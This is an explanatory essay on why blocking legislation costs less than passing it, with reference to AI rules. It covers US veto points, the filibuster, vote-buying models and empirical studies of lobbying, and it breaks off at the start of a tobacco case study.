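# Why blocking legislation is cheaper than passing it, and what that means for AI rules

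## Why stopping a bill costs less than passing one

In the United States, as in most democracies, a bill becomes law only if its supporters win a series of separate decisions, so opponents can stop it by winning any one of them. Political scientists call each stage at which somebody can stop a proposal a veto point, and they call current policy, which continues if nobody acts, the status quo. People who prefer the status quo therefore have an advantage over people who want to change it, and more veto points usually increase that advantage.

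Stopping a bill costs less than passing one, and this affects the debate over AI rules. Some groups want legally binding rules, with penalties for violations, for the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Others want to prevent such rules or remove the ones that some states have passed. Each side sometimes needs a new law and sometimes only needs to stop one, and blocking works the same way for both.

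### From introduction to the courts

When a member of the House of Representatives introduces a bill, the Speaker refers it to one or more committees. A committee doesn't have to act on the bill. Its chair decides whether to hold a hearing and a vote, and most bills never leave committee. Supporters can get around a chair with a discharge petition, but that requires the signatures of 218 of the 435 members, and majority-party members who sign defy their own leaders. A bill that leaves committee normally goes to the House Rules Committee, which writes a rule setting how long debate will last and which amendments members may offer. Without that rule, or a two-thirds vote to suspend the usual procedure, a contested bill rarely reaches the floor. If it does, it needs a majority of those voting to pass.

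The Senate repeats much of this process, with its own committees, a majority leader who controls the calendar, and far looser limits on debate. If the two chambers pass different texts, they must agree on one, by trading amendments or through a conference committee, and then each must pass it. The president can sign or veto the result. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers and seldom happens. Between 1789 and 1992, presidents issued 1,448 regular vetoes, and Congress overrode 104 of them, about 7 percent. Presidents killed another 1,067 bills in those years by pocket veto, which means leaving a bill unsigned after Congress has adjourned, and which Congress cannot override.

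Opponents can still block a law after it is signed. Anyone the law injures can sue, a federal judge can suspend it while the case proceeds, and a higher court can strike it down permanently. If the law leaves details to an agency, opponents can also contest the text of the agency's rule and then its legality.

By a coarse count, a contested bill faces eight veto points: a House committee, the Rules Committee, the House floor, a Senate committee, the Senate floor, the agreement between the chambers, the president and the courts. Some bills skip a few of these, since party leaders can bring a text straight to the floor or attach it to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defense bill.

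### The 60-vote threshold and the way around it

For most contested bills, the Senate floor is the hardest of the eight. Senate rules set no general limit on debate, so a minority can prevent a vote by refusing to let debate end, a tactic called the filibuster. Since 1975, the motion to end debate on a bill, called cloture, has required three-fifths of the whole Senate, or 60 of 100 members. Forty-one senators can therefore stop a bill that 59 support. They do not have to give speeches or even attend, because the threshold is based on the full membership and an absence has the same effect as a no vote. Supporters must find 60 senators and get them to the floor to vote.

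A majority can try to make objectors work harder by insisting on a talking filibuster, in which the Senate stays on one bill until they run out of speeches. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Republicans Don't Need Cloture to Overcome SAVE America Act Filibuster* (2026) argued for using this method to pass the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voting rules. But the majority can do little else with the floor while a talking filibuster lasts, so much of the burden still falls on the bill's supporters. Democracy Docket, a voting-rights news site founded by a Democratic election lawyer, cited a source close to Majority Leader John Thune who expected unlimited amendments, two speeches per question and a fight that could last for months. In 1964, southern Democrats held up the Civil Rights Act for 60 days before a cloture vote ended the debate.

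The same bill stalled in the Senate even though Republicans held the White House and both chambers. President Trump called it his "No. 1 priority", and the House passed it by 218 to 213 in February 2026. In August, as Fortune (2026) reported, Trump wound down a weeks-long campaign to press Thune to pass the bill and to demand that the Senate drop its filibuster rules. The Senate had done neither. The filibuster threshold was only one obstacle, because the bill also lacked enough support among Republicans.

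Budget reconciliation, a procedure that Congress created in 1974, exempts one large class of bills from the 60-vote requirement. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution that instructs committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit. The Senate may debate the resulting bill for no more than 20 hours, after which a simple majority can pass it. Under the Byrd rule, however, any senator may object to a provision that has no effect on the budget, or whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to its policy purpose. If the chair upholds the objection, setting it aside takes 60 votes. The rule usually allows a tax but excludes a safety standard that neither raises nor spends money.

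Republicans tried to put the SAVE America Act on this track too. An amendment to add it to an immigration funding package failed 48 to 50 in June 2026, according to Democracy Docket's *Senate rejects yet another GOP push to revive SAVE America Act* (2026). The amendment fell short of a simple majority and still faced a 60-vote threshold.

### Multiplying the odds

Suppose a bill must pass five stages and has an 80 percent chance at each, independently of the others. Its chance of passing all five is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent, so it fails about two times in three despite being a strong favorite at every stage.

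If opponents put all their effort into one stage and halve the bill's chance of passing it, from 0.8 to 0.4, the overall chance also halves, from 0.33 to 0.16. To offset this, supporters would have to raise the chance at each of the other four stages from 0.8 to about 0.95. Supporters gain much less from concentrating their effort on one stage. Even making one of the original five stages certain would have raised the overall chance only from 0.33 to 0.41.

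Supporters of a bill have to pay to get it through every stage, while opponents can pay to stop it only at the cheapest one. If each of five stages costs supporters $2 million, they spend $10 million in total. An opponent who has one friendly committee chair may need only a small fraction of $2 million. Opponents who lose in committee can also try again on the floor, but supporters who lose in committee have usually lost for that Congress.

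In practice the stages are not independent, which weakens the first half of the calculation. When one party controls both chambers and the White House, a bill its leaders want may be almost as likely to clear the fifth stage as the first. In the extreme case, where a single fact decides all five stages, the bill's chance of passing stays at 0.8. Multiplying the five chances therefore overstates the danger to a party's own priorities. The second half of the calculation is less affected, because even in the extreme case, an opponent who gains control of one stage and halves the chance of clearing it cuts the total from 0.8 to 0.4.

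### Whose agreement, and who turns up

The previous calculation counts stages, while George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) counts the people or bodies whose agreement is necessary to change policy. These veto players include the House, the Senate and the president in the United States, or the parties of a governing coalition in a parliamentary system. Suppose three veto players' ideal levels of regulation are 3, 6 and 8, on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (very strict), and each accepts a change only if it brings policy closer to their ideal. If policy is at 5, the first wants it lower and the other two want it higher, so it stays at 5. Policy is stuck in the same way at any starting point between 3 and 8. If policy is at 1, all three will accept some increase, but the first will accept nothing beyond 5, because 5 is as far from 3 as 1 is.

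Adding a fourth veto player who prefers 5 changes none of this. Adding one who prefers 2 narrows the possible changes from a starting point of 1 to those between 1 and 3. Tsebelis therefore warns against simply counting veto points, since eight held by people who agree with one another may obstruct less than two held by people who disagree.

Keith Krehbiel applied similar reasoning to Congress in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) and identified the members on whom a bill depends. If the 100 senators are ranked from most to least supportive of a bill, the 60th is the pivotal legislator, whose vote decides whether the bill reaches the required majority. If the president opposes the bill, the pivot moves to the 67th senator and the 290th member of the House. A party with 53 Senate seats has to win over seven members of the other party, so Krehbiel expected gridlock even when one party controls the government.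 Opponents of a bill can therefore direct their spending at the 60th senator and the 40 less supportive ones, since holding those 41 votes is enough to stop it.

Neither theory explains who turns up to lobby. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with large individual stakes organize more easily than large groups with small ones. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $100 million each and be worth $10 each to 100 million people. The public would gain $1 billion, twice what the companies would lose. Yet each company has good reason to spend millions against the rule, and among five companies everyone can see who is not contributing. Hardly anyone will give up an afternoon for $10, and people who do nothing get the benefit anyway. Large groups therefore start at a disadvantage, though they can overcome it by offering benefits that only members receive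 in return for their dues, or by finding a patron to pay the costs.

Olson's logic applies to passing laws as well as blocking them. The same five companies could organize to obtain a subsidy, and a Cato Institute review of two books on lobbying summarizes him as arguing that the economics of organization foster policies that favor particular groups over the larger public. A diffuse group that needs a new law has two disadvantages, because it is harder to organize and passing a bill is harder than stopping one.

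### A price for votes

*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) introduced the model that most later work uses to study how much more a bill's supporters must spend than its opponents. Two lobbies bid for legislators' votes. The lobby that wants the bill moves first and promises payments to chosen members for voting yes. The lobby that wants the status quo sees those promises and then makes its own. The members vote, and the lobbies pay what they promised. "Payment" can stand for anything a legislator values, such as campaign help or a project in the home district.

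Suppose a bill needs 51 yes votes from 100 legislators who do not care about it either way, and an opponent will spend up to W to stop it. The opponent needs 50 no votes. If supporters pay the same sum to each of m legislators, the opponent can buy the other 100 − m votes for almost nothing. The opponent then has to win over only 50 − (100 − m), or m − 50, of the paid legislators, by offering each more than the supporters did. The supporters are safe only if this would cost the opponent at least W, so they must pay W/(m − 50) per legislator, or mW/(m − 50) in total.

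| Yes votes needed | Members paid (m) | Paid votes the opponent must win back | Price per vote | Supporters' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 51 | 1 | W | 51W |
| 51 | 60 | 10 | W/10 | 6W |
| 51 | 100 | 50 | W/50 | 2W |
| 60 | 60 | 1 | W | 60W |
| 60 | 80 | 21 | W/21 | 3.8W |
| 60 | 100 | 41 | W/41 | 2.4W |

A bare majority is the most expensive coalition to buy. If supporters pay only 51 members, losing any one of them sinks the bill, so each must receive enough to withstand an offer of the opponent's whole budget. With spare votes, the opponent has to win over more than one member to defeat the bill, so supporters can pay each member less. Groseclose and Snyder were mainly interested in the conclusion that large majorities can cost less than small ones. The bottom of each half of the table matters more here, because it shows that even supporters who spend as efficiently as possible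 need twice the opponent's money under majority rule and about 2.4 times under the 60-vote rule.

Le Breton and Zaporozhets (2008), in *Sequential Legislative Lobbying under Political Certainty*, extended the calculation to other voting rules. In a chamber of n equal members, any q of whom can block a bill, supporters need n/q times the opponent's money. If every member has a veto, they need n times as much. In the United Nations Security Council, five permanent members have vetoes and a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes. Supporters there need 6.43 times the opponent's money, because they must have an amount equal to all of it for each permanent member and a seventh of it for each of the other ten.

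Where a bill must pass several chambers, the multiples add up. For the US system, with a House, a Senate, a vice president who breaks ties, a presidential veto and the possibility of an override, Le Breton and Zaporozhets get a total of 4.31. The House accounts for almost 2W, and so does the Senate, at W/51 per senator. The president's price is only W/3, because an opponent who buys a veto also needs a little over a third of one chamber to sustain it, and 34 senators at W/51 each cost two-thirds of W. Myerson and Diermeier (1999), in *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures*, had treated the override as insignificant and reached 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Neither figure includes the filibuster. If the Senate requires 60 votes, Le Breton and Zaporozhets's method gives about 4.8.

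Myerson and Diermeier also suggested why hurdles accumulate. If legislators benefit from lobbies' offers, a chamber that shares power with a second chamber and a president can gain by creating veto players of its own or requiring more than a simple majority.

The 4.31 figure combines two advantages that opponents have, moving last and having many places to block a bill. Reversing the order of play separates them. In one chamber of 100 with a 51-vote rule, opponents who must commit their money first need 1.96 times the supporters' money. Supporters faced almost exactly the same multiple when they went first, so moving last accounts for nearly all of the advantage in that setting. In the full US system, opponents who go first need only 1.75 times the supporters' money, while supporters who go first need 4.31 times the opponents' money. That gap comes from the veto points. Le Breton and Zaporozhets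 also find that opponents who go first offer House members nothing and concentrate on the Senate and the White House, where blocking costs least.

### Winning without spending

Now suppose that supporters can raise only 1.5W in a single chamber under majority rule. Whatever they offer, the opponent could still win over 50 legislators for less than W. Supporters can foresee this, so they offer nothing and the bill fails. Le Breton, Sudhölter and Zaporozhets (2012) proved a version of this result for voting rules in general in *Sequential legislative lobbying*. Below the required multiple, supporters make no offers, and if legislators are indifferent, the opponent pays nothing either. Above it, supporters pay, the opponent does not respond, and the bill passes. Supporters therefore give up or pay a multiple of W because of what the opponent could spend, even if it spends nothing.

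A disclosure report from such a contest would show an idle opponent and a bill that went nowhere. Some real cases look like this. According to the Cato Institute review, Frank Baumgartner and his co-authors followed 98 policy issues in Washington and saw little change on most of them. They found that defenders of existing policy often did not need to mobilize at all. Still, we can't tell from spending totals whether an idle opponent was feared or uninterested.

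### What the model takes for granted

The assumption that legislators are indifferent is the easiest to attack. de Figueriedo and Cameron (2015), in *Informational Lobbying and Counter-Lobbying over Budgets*, note that Baumgartner's group found few neutral targets of lobbying, and that most "clearly had a preferred side in the debate." If members lean toward the bill, supporters can win with a smaller stake. Le Breton and Zaporozhets measure the leaning by the dollars each legislator would want in return for giving up one dollar of public benefit. Let A be the sum of these amounts across the chamber, and suppose supporters would need a stake at least h times the opponent's if legislators were indifferent. They now need at least (h + A)/(1 + A) times the opponent's stake. With h at 2, that minimum is 1.5 when A is 1 and 1.1 when A is 9. Blocking also stops being free, because the opponent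 has to pay a blocking coalition, a group large enough to stop the bill, to vote against its own inclination. If most members lean against the bill, supporters must pay at least enough of them to make up a majority.

Lobbies also do not mainly buy votes. De Figueiredo and Cameron cite estimates for the late 1990s of about $300 million a year in contributions to congressional campaigns, against about $1.5 billion a year for lobbying Congress, much of it spent on gathering and presenting information. Information is not priced per vote, and one good argument can persuade many members at once. The multiples are best read as describing how rules and timing favor one side, and only as a rough forecast of what each side will spend.

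The order of moves also matters a lot. Eddie Dekel, Matthew Jackson and Asher Wolinsky let both sides keep raising their bids. In that version, according to Le Breton and Zaporozhets, the last mover's advantage disappears, and when budgets are fixed, the winner is the side with the larger sum of its budget and half the value that legislators place on voting its way. Which version is closer to Congress probably depends on who controls the calendar. The opponent has time for a final reply if the sponsor's vote is already scheduled, but much less if a majority leader can call the vote on the day the count reaches 60.

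The model also assumes that lobbies know exactly what each legislator wants. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024) study a buyer who does not know this, and who can exploit members' uncertainty about whether their own votes will be decisive. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, found a mistake in the original proofs and showed that one of Groseclose and Snyder's conditions for a bare majority to form was wrong. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted this and restored the result by adding the assumption that the winning side does not pay every member of its coalition. The figures for indifferent legislators do not depend on that condition.

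The most consequential change to the basic model, which treats the bill's text and W as fixed, is to let somebody choose what the bill contains. In practice a sponsor can trim a bill, and a milder bill threatens its opponents with a smaller loss, which lowers W and the amount supporters must spend. Schneider (2014) modeled lobbying and the proposal as determining each other and found that the second mover's advantage may turn into a disadvantage. An earlier version, *The Larger the Better?*, also showed that a lobby can lose by growing, because a proposer who sympathizes with it may respond by writing a bill that suits the other side. Opponents therefore have the greatest advantage when sponsors will not or cannot amend the bill. If sponsors are flexible, opponents may get what they want through changes to the text, which would not show up in a count of bills passed and failed.

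### Who holds the advantage

The advantage goes to the side that prefers the default outcome, which is what happens if nobody decides anything. This is usually the status quo, but legislators can change it. A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date, so its supporters then need the votes to keep it. Congress wrote the 2017 cuts in individual income tax to expire after 2025, partly because the Byrd rule bars reconciliation bills from adding to deficits beyond the period the budget covers. Inaction in 2025 would therefore have led to a tax increase, and Congress extended the cuts. Similarly, annual funding bills are must-pass bills because parts of the government shut down if they fail, which few legislators want.

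Industry benefits from veto points only when it prefers existing law. A company that wants a subsidy, or relief from an existing rule, has to clear the same veto points as a consumer group that wants a new rule. James Madison defended the Senate in *Federalist* No. 62 as an "additional impediment" to improper legislation. In *The Case for Gridlock*, Marcus Ethridge argues that such impediments protect the public by making it harder for organized interests to extract favors from Congress. He thinks those interests do better before administrative agencies, where the general public is absent.

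Businesses can also prefer the status quo and still lose. In *Interest group success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) assembled the positions of more than a thousand non-state actors and argue that business is less successful overall than citizen groups in European Union lawmaking. It can protect its interests where few groups contest an issue or where the European Parliament has a restricted role. Olson's small, well-organized group may start lobbying early, but that does not guarantee it will win once opponents lobby too.

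In a federal system, the difficulty of passing laws can both help and hurt the same company. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can use this power, known as preemption, to set a minimum standard that states may exceed or a maximum that they may not. A company that opposes a federal rule benefits when Congress does nothing, but state laws then stay in force. If the company wants Congress to override those laws too, it needs a bill to pass with a House majority, 60 senators and the president's signature. In 2025 the Senate rejected one such override, of state AI laws, by 99 votes to 1. If Congress did override state laws and put nothing in their place, the absence of rules would become the status quo, and supporters of regulation would need 60 senators to change it.

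## What studies of lobbying found about the advantage of the status quo

If stopping a bill costs less than passing one, groups that defend existing policy should win more often than their budgets alone would predict. Testing this requires a fair sample of the issues lobbyists work on. Famous cases are a biased sample because journalists and scholars tend to pick fights that were scandalous or reached a final vote. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues tried to build a fair sample.

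### Ninety-eight issues

Organizations that lobby the US government must report which areas they lobbied on and how much they spent. Baumgartner's group drew at random from these reports, so the organizations that filed most often were the most likely to enter the sample. The researchers then asked a lobbyist on each organization's staff to name the last federal issue that had crossed his or her desk. This gave them 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from normal trade relations with China to Medicaid payments for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years.

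They counted everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue as one "side", whether or not the members worked together. The 98 issues had 214 sides. Most often one side wanted a particular change and another wanted none, though 16 issues had only one side. The sides included 2,221 advocates, or about 23 per issue. About 40 percent of the advocates were government officials who were themselves pushing for an outcome.

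The sample leans toward Congress because the lobbyists worked in government relations offices and were less likely to think of a lawsuit or a technical dispute with an agency. The results therefore provide little evidence about blocking in the courts.

After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues, had changed modestly on 13 and had changed significantly on 17. After four years, it was unchanged on 58, modestly changed on 13 and significantly changed on 27. About two-thirds of the changes by then were large, and the winners usually got most or all of what they wanted. One was a federal rule that cut the permitted sulfur in gasoline by 90 percent and threatened small refineries in the West with bankruptcy. Baumgartner and colleagues attribute this pattern to scarce attention. Congressional leaders rarely take up an issue until somebody has convinced them that existing policy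 is seriously flawed, and by then a small adjustment seems hardly worth their time. A company that likes existing policy therefore faces a small risk of a very large loss, which is a good reason to keep lobbyists on staff even in quiet years.

Some of this inertia arose without any organized opposition. In 1999 telephone companies began campaigning to abolish a 3 percent federal tax on phone bills, introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups supported them, no organized opposition formed, and the House passed their bill in May 2000 with two votes against. Senate leaders had other priorities and postponed it. Supporters then attached it to a spending bill, which the president vetoed for other reasons. By the next Congress the budget surplus had gone, and the proposal died in committee. More than 40 percent of the sides in the study complained of a lack of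 attention, interest or support. Defenders of the status quo therefore sometimes win without lobbying, because Congress never gets around to the bill. Supporters of change also split among themselves on 22 issues, while defenders of the status quo almost always formed a single side.

Opponents who stop a bill cheaply may also have to pay to stop it again two years later. Lobbying continued past the first two years on 87 of the 98 issues, and the share of issues with some policy change rose from 31 percent after two years to 41 percent after four. Farm groups that wanted to sell food to Cuba had their bill reintroduced in every Congress from 2001 until the book was written.

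### Where money made a difference

The book's best-known finding is that money explained very little about who won. According to the publisher's synopsis, resources account for less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. Baumgartner's group combined ten measures of a side's resources, including lobbying spending, campaign contributions and membership, into one index. Its correlation with success was 0.08, so it accounted for about 0.6 percent of the variation (0.08 squared). The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52 percent of issues, and the side that gave more to campaigns did so on 47 percent.

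These figures combine sides that wanted change with sides that didn't. The researchers also estimated a separate model for each group, using a side's resources relative to its opponents' and controlling for factors such as the position of the president's administration.

| Side | What varies | Chance of success after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Defending the status quo | Relative resources, from the 20th to the 80th percentile | 76% to 94% |
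| Defending the status quo | Administration joins the push for change | 88% to 29% |
| Seeking change | Relative resources, from the 20th to the 80th percentile | 17% to 32% |
| Seeking change | Administration joins the defense | 24% to 6% |

A poorly funded defender had a 76 percent chance of success, compared with 32 percent for a well-funded challenger. Extra resources also seem to have helped defenders more. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of resources multiplied a defender's odds of winning by about five and a challenger's by a little over two. This is what one would expect if blocking takes few resources, but the models are based on only 63 and 107 sides, and the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. After four years, the effect of resources was weaker for defenders and had disappeared for challengers.

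The administration made a bigger difference than money did. Policy changed significantly within two years on seven of the 12 issues where the administration actively opposed the status quo, but on only one of the 18 where it actively defended it. Drug companies had more resources than the groups that wanted cheap generic AIDS drugs for Africa, and Congress dropped the trade bill provision that would have allowed them. President Clinton then put the provision into effect by executive order.

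Large imbalances in resources were rare. The challengers were much richer than the defenders on 12 issues, and policy changed on five. That rate, 42 percent, is close to the 40 percent for all issues with organized interests on both sides. The defenders were much richer on seven issues, and policy changed on one. Baumgartner's group concluded from these 19 cases that "the wealthy side tends to win", but the results support that more strongly for rich defenders than for rich challengers.

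### Why a weak correlation is compatible with cheap blocking

Well-funded sides usually faced well-funded opponents. The correlation between the two sides' resources was 0.44 on issues where policy stayed the same and 0.40 where it changed. Money on one side tends to offset money on the other, so a side's wealth predicts little about whether it wins, even if either side would have lost without its money.

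Coalitions also mixed rich and poor groups. The phone companies recruited consumer organizations to give their campaign, in one member's words, "a human face". Drug companies and AIDS activists, who usually opposed each other, lobbied together for federal money to buy AIDS drugs. Each company contributed $5,000 and each activist group $500. Everyone on a side gets the same outcome, so a poor group with rich allies wins as often as they do. Mahoney and Baumgartner (2015) later found that officials respond to the overall structure of a conflict rather than to the resources of individual lobbying groups.

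Baumgartner's group suggest that people may mobilize to defend existing policy only when a challenge has a real chance of success. If so, defenders spend most when they are most likely to lose, and nothing on bills that would fail anyway. A simple comparison of spending and outcomes will then make their money look useless, just as comparing hospital patients may make treatment look harmful because the sickest receive the most. The vote-buying model also implies that such comparisons can mislead, because an opponent who could afford to respond may never have to.

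Existing policy also reflects earlier lobbying. When the book appeared, banks made student loans and the federal government guaranteed repayment, which gave the banks a steady profit at little risk. To keep it, they only had to stop Congress from changing the program. Researchers who score attempts to change policy will record the banks' success as no change and miss the advantage the banks had already won. Congress eventually ended the program in 2010 through budget reconciliation.

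This shows only that the low cost of blocking legislation could produce a weak correlation between money and success. The correlation would also be weak if money made no difference.

### Lobbying for and lobbying against

*Negative Lobbying and Policy Outcomes* (2012), by the political scientist Amy McKay, compared lobbying for and against similar proposals and found that lobbying against them was more effective. *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, a literature review on the Effective Altruism Forum, concluded with 70 percent confidence that money spent lobbying against a proposal is more effective than money spent lobbying for one. The review drew on McKay's work, Gregory Caldeira and John Wright's study of Senate votes on Supreme Court nominees, and research on tariffs by Rodney Ludema, Anna Maria Mayda and Prachi Mishra.

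The tariff research is probably the most informative of these. Between 1999 and 2006, Congress considered about 1,400 bills to suspend the tariff on some imported product. Typically a firm that buys the product wants the suspension, and a domestic producer may object. The three economists found that spending against a suspension had a larger effect than spending for it. Public opinion can't explain this result, because hardly anyone else notices these bills. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes research with a similar finding on the 2009 climate bill, where lobbying by firms expecting to lose money was more effective than lobbying by firms expecting to gain.

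*For lobbyists, money doesn't buy policy, but it can buy things* describes McKay's separate test of whether money buys success. Nearly 800 lobbyists each discussed up to five proposals, which gave more than 3,000 observations on 77 issues. McKay measured success by the lobbyist's own assessment, by the average assessment of lobbyists on the same side, and by whether the proposal became law. An organization's income, its membership and whether it had a political action committee predicted none of these measures. Business lobbyists were no more likely to win than public-interest lobbyists, though they believed they had won more often.

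McKay also found that contract lobbyists and firms with long experience in Washington were on the winning side less often, and she infers that clients turn to them when success looks harder. Lobbying in more venues, such as Congress, agencies and courts, was associated with greater success, and richer groups did more of it. This would help blockers in particular, because each additional venue is another place to stop a proposal. The evidence is old, however. The interviews appear to come from a survey of 776 lobbyists in 1983 and 1984 that *Presidential Position-Taking, Presidential Success, and Interest Group Activity* (McKay and Webb, 2018) also used.

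### What majorities get

Lobbyists mostly work on issues the public has never heard of, while pollsters ask about proposals that are already in the news. The political scientist Martin Gilens collected survey answers on 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each within four years. Using these data, Gilens and Page (2014) found in *Testing Theories of American Politics* that changes favored by a narrow majority of the public were adopted about 30 percent of the time, and those favored by 80 percent were adopted only about 43 percent of the time.

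Affluent Americans also had trouble getting change. Proposals supported by four in five people at the 90th income percentile succeeded about 45 percent of the time, compared with about 18 percent for those supported by only one in five. Gilens and Page attribute the low rate of change partly to a "strong status quo bias" in the political system. They may overstate this bias somewhat, because pollsters often ask about several rival plans for the same problem, and usually at most one can pass even if a majority likes them all.

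The paper became famous for a different claim, that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" on policy, while economic elites and business groups have a lot. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, reanalyzed Gilens's data and disputes the part about income. The preferences of middle-income and affluent people are so closely correlated (0.94) that it is hard to tell which group policy follows. Gilens dealt with this by looking only at proposals on which two income groups differed by more than ten percentage points.

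Enns divides those proposals into the ones that affluent people liked better than poor people did and the ones they liked less. Within each set, a proposal's chance of adoption rose with its support among either group. But the proposals that affluent people liked better were adopted more often overall and, because of how Enns divided them, tended to have less support among the poor. Pooling the two sets therefore flattens the relationship between adoption and support among the poor. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend present in each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. Enns concludes only that these data can't settle whether rich and poor have equal influence. He also finds that policy change follows the preferences of the public as a whole, even after accounting for the positions of business and mass-membership groups.

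None of this changes the fact that more than half of popular proposals fail. *When do the rich win*, an earlier reply to Gilens and Page, found that majorities of the middle class and the rich agree in nearly 90 percent of cases, so conflict between income groups can't be the main obstacle. Better explanations are veto points, a crowded agenda, and organized opponents whose views don't match those of either group.

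### When proposals usually pass

In the European Union, by contrast, legislative proposals seldom fail. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all legislation, and the member states' governments, meeting in the Council, decide on it, usually together with the European Parliament. Dür and colleagues report that of 125 proposals from 2008, 108 had become law by the time they wrote, and only eight had lapsed or been withdrawn.

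For 70 proposals from 2008 to 2010, researchers asked Commission officials to place each lobbying group's ideal outcome, the default outcome and the final decision on a scale from 0 to 100 for each disputed issue. A group's score is the distance from its ideal to the default, minus the distance from its ideal to the final decision. On one issue, limits on the noise of car tires, manufacturers wanted the default, which was at 0, environmental groups wanted 100, and the final decision was at 75. The manufacturers therefore scored −75 and the environmental groups +75.

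Across 112 issues, citizen groups had an average score of +25 and business groups −2. Citizen groups gained 65 percent of the time and lost 12 percent of the time, while business groups gained 39 percent of the time and lost 44 percent. More than a third of the business groups wanted exactly the default outcome, so they could not score above zero, but Dür and colleagues get the same result when they leave those groups out. Where the Parliament had only a limited role, business groups averaged +24 and citizen groups +14.

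Business defends the status quo in most of these disputes, but once the Commission has made a proposal, the status quo is no longer the likely result. The Commission sounds out governments and interest groups first and proposes a change only if it expects enough support. Opponents' best chance to block a change may therefore come before there is a proposal, which a study of proposals would miss. Marshall, Dür and Bernhagen list this first among the objections to their own finding in *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*. They had earlier pointed out that many Commission proposals are the opposite of what business wants, which suggests that business doesn't control the agenda either. Their later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, concludes more mildly that business is no more influential than other interests.

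### Public attention

Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business gets its way mainly on issues that voters ignore. His cases were rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters take an interest in such rules, so politicians gain little by learning about them and defer to the managers who know them best. When voters start to care, politicians have a reason to defy business, and the managers' expertise gives them less influence. If he is right, publicity should make it harder for business to block legislation.

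Baumgartner's group measured how much attention the media and government gave each of their 98 issues and found that attention was only weakly related to policy change.

| Attention | Issues | Policy changed within four years |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29 | 9 (31%) |
| Moderate | 35 | 12 (34%) |
| High | 27 | 15 (56%) |
| Very high | 7 | 4 (57%) |

The correlation was 0.11 and not statistically significant. Still, policy changed on a third of the issues in the top two rows and on more than half of those in the bottom two. Dividing the table there after seeing the numbers exaggerates the contrast, but the figures don't rule out a sizable effect. The direction of causation is also unclear, because reporters pay more attention when change is likely. Three of the four most prominent changes were major presidential initiatives.

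Culpepper's claim is about who wins, but this table only records whether policy changed. One of the most prominent changes was permanent normal trade relations with China, which many business groups had lobbied for. Publicity may have helped them overcome their opponents. It also attracts money, since sides with more resources tended to work on more prominent issues.

The European data do record who won. Dür and colleagues found no relationship between the number of newspaper reports on a proposal and a group's success. Business and citizen groups did about equally well when there was little conflict among the groups, but business fell behind as their positions spread apart. The sample left out nearly all proposals that fewer than two of five leading newspapers had mentioned, so it provides little evidence about the quiet issues on which Culpepper expects business to do best. *Informational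 lobbying theory and effectiveness* favors his view, though with only 65 percent confidence, and cites several earlier reviews that found lobbying more effective when the public isn't watching.

Organized opponents may therefore matter more than news coverage to a group trying to block legislation. In Washington, business won nine of 11 issues against labor unions, but only nine of 16 against coalitions of citizen groups with unions or professional associations. Baumgartner's group also cites Mark Smith's finding that the US Chamber of Commerce was largely unable to get what it wanted. Issues that unite business also tend to mobilize unions, environmentalists and consumer groups.

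### Proposals that nobody makes

Most of these studies measure success, which is easier to observe than influence. When a group's preferred policy survives, the group may have saved it, or the policy might have survived anyway. Asking lobbyists doesn't solve this problem, because they rate their own success higher than objective measures do, according to evidence cited in *The challenges with measuring the impact of lobbying*. Official US disclosures are incomplete because they leave out the cost of mobilizing citizens to contact Congress.

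David Lowery, whose work the Effective Altruism Forum review summarizes, adds that researchers have mostly studied large and controversial issues, where public opinion most limits what lobbyists can achieve. A single lobbyist might have far more effect on the majority of proposals, which attract little or no lobbying. The random sample of 98 issues reduces this problem, but it still contains only issues that somebody was working on.

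The largest gap in these studies is the proposals that nobody made because they expected to lose. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that issues with no chance never entered their sample, since no lobbyist would have worked on them. Suppose groups want 100 changes, but nobody works on 50 of them because opponents would certainly defeat them. If 20 of the other 50 succeed, a researcher will observe a success rate of 40 percent, although only 20 percent of the changes people wanted came about. Opponents stopped the 50 that nobody worked on without spending anything, and no lobbying report or vote would record it.

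The same selection affects the content of bills. If a sponsor weakens a bill before introducing it and the bill passes, a researcher will record a full success. *Interest Group Influence on Policy Proposals and Passage* (Bos 2025) models both the drafting of a proposal and the lobbying over its passage. In the model, an interest group can offer a legislator a ready-made proposal, and the group and its opponent then spend money to influence whether it passes. That spending alone can't measure what either side gained or lost during drafting. Histories of individual bills can recover some of what happened at that stage if participants kept the drafts they shelved or later explained why they had dropped a provision.

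## Tobacco: the defeat of the 1998 Senate bill and the routes around Congress

The Senate dropped John McCain's tobacco bill in June 1998, even though 57 senators had voted to move it forward. Reporters later pieced together what party leaders had told each other in private, so the history of the bill includes decisions that spending reports and vote counts don't show. People who wanted stricter tobacco rules also tried state lawsuits, a federal agency, city councils, state legislatures and a treaty, and the cigarette companies found ways to resist in nearly all of them.

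### How the McCain bill died

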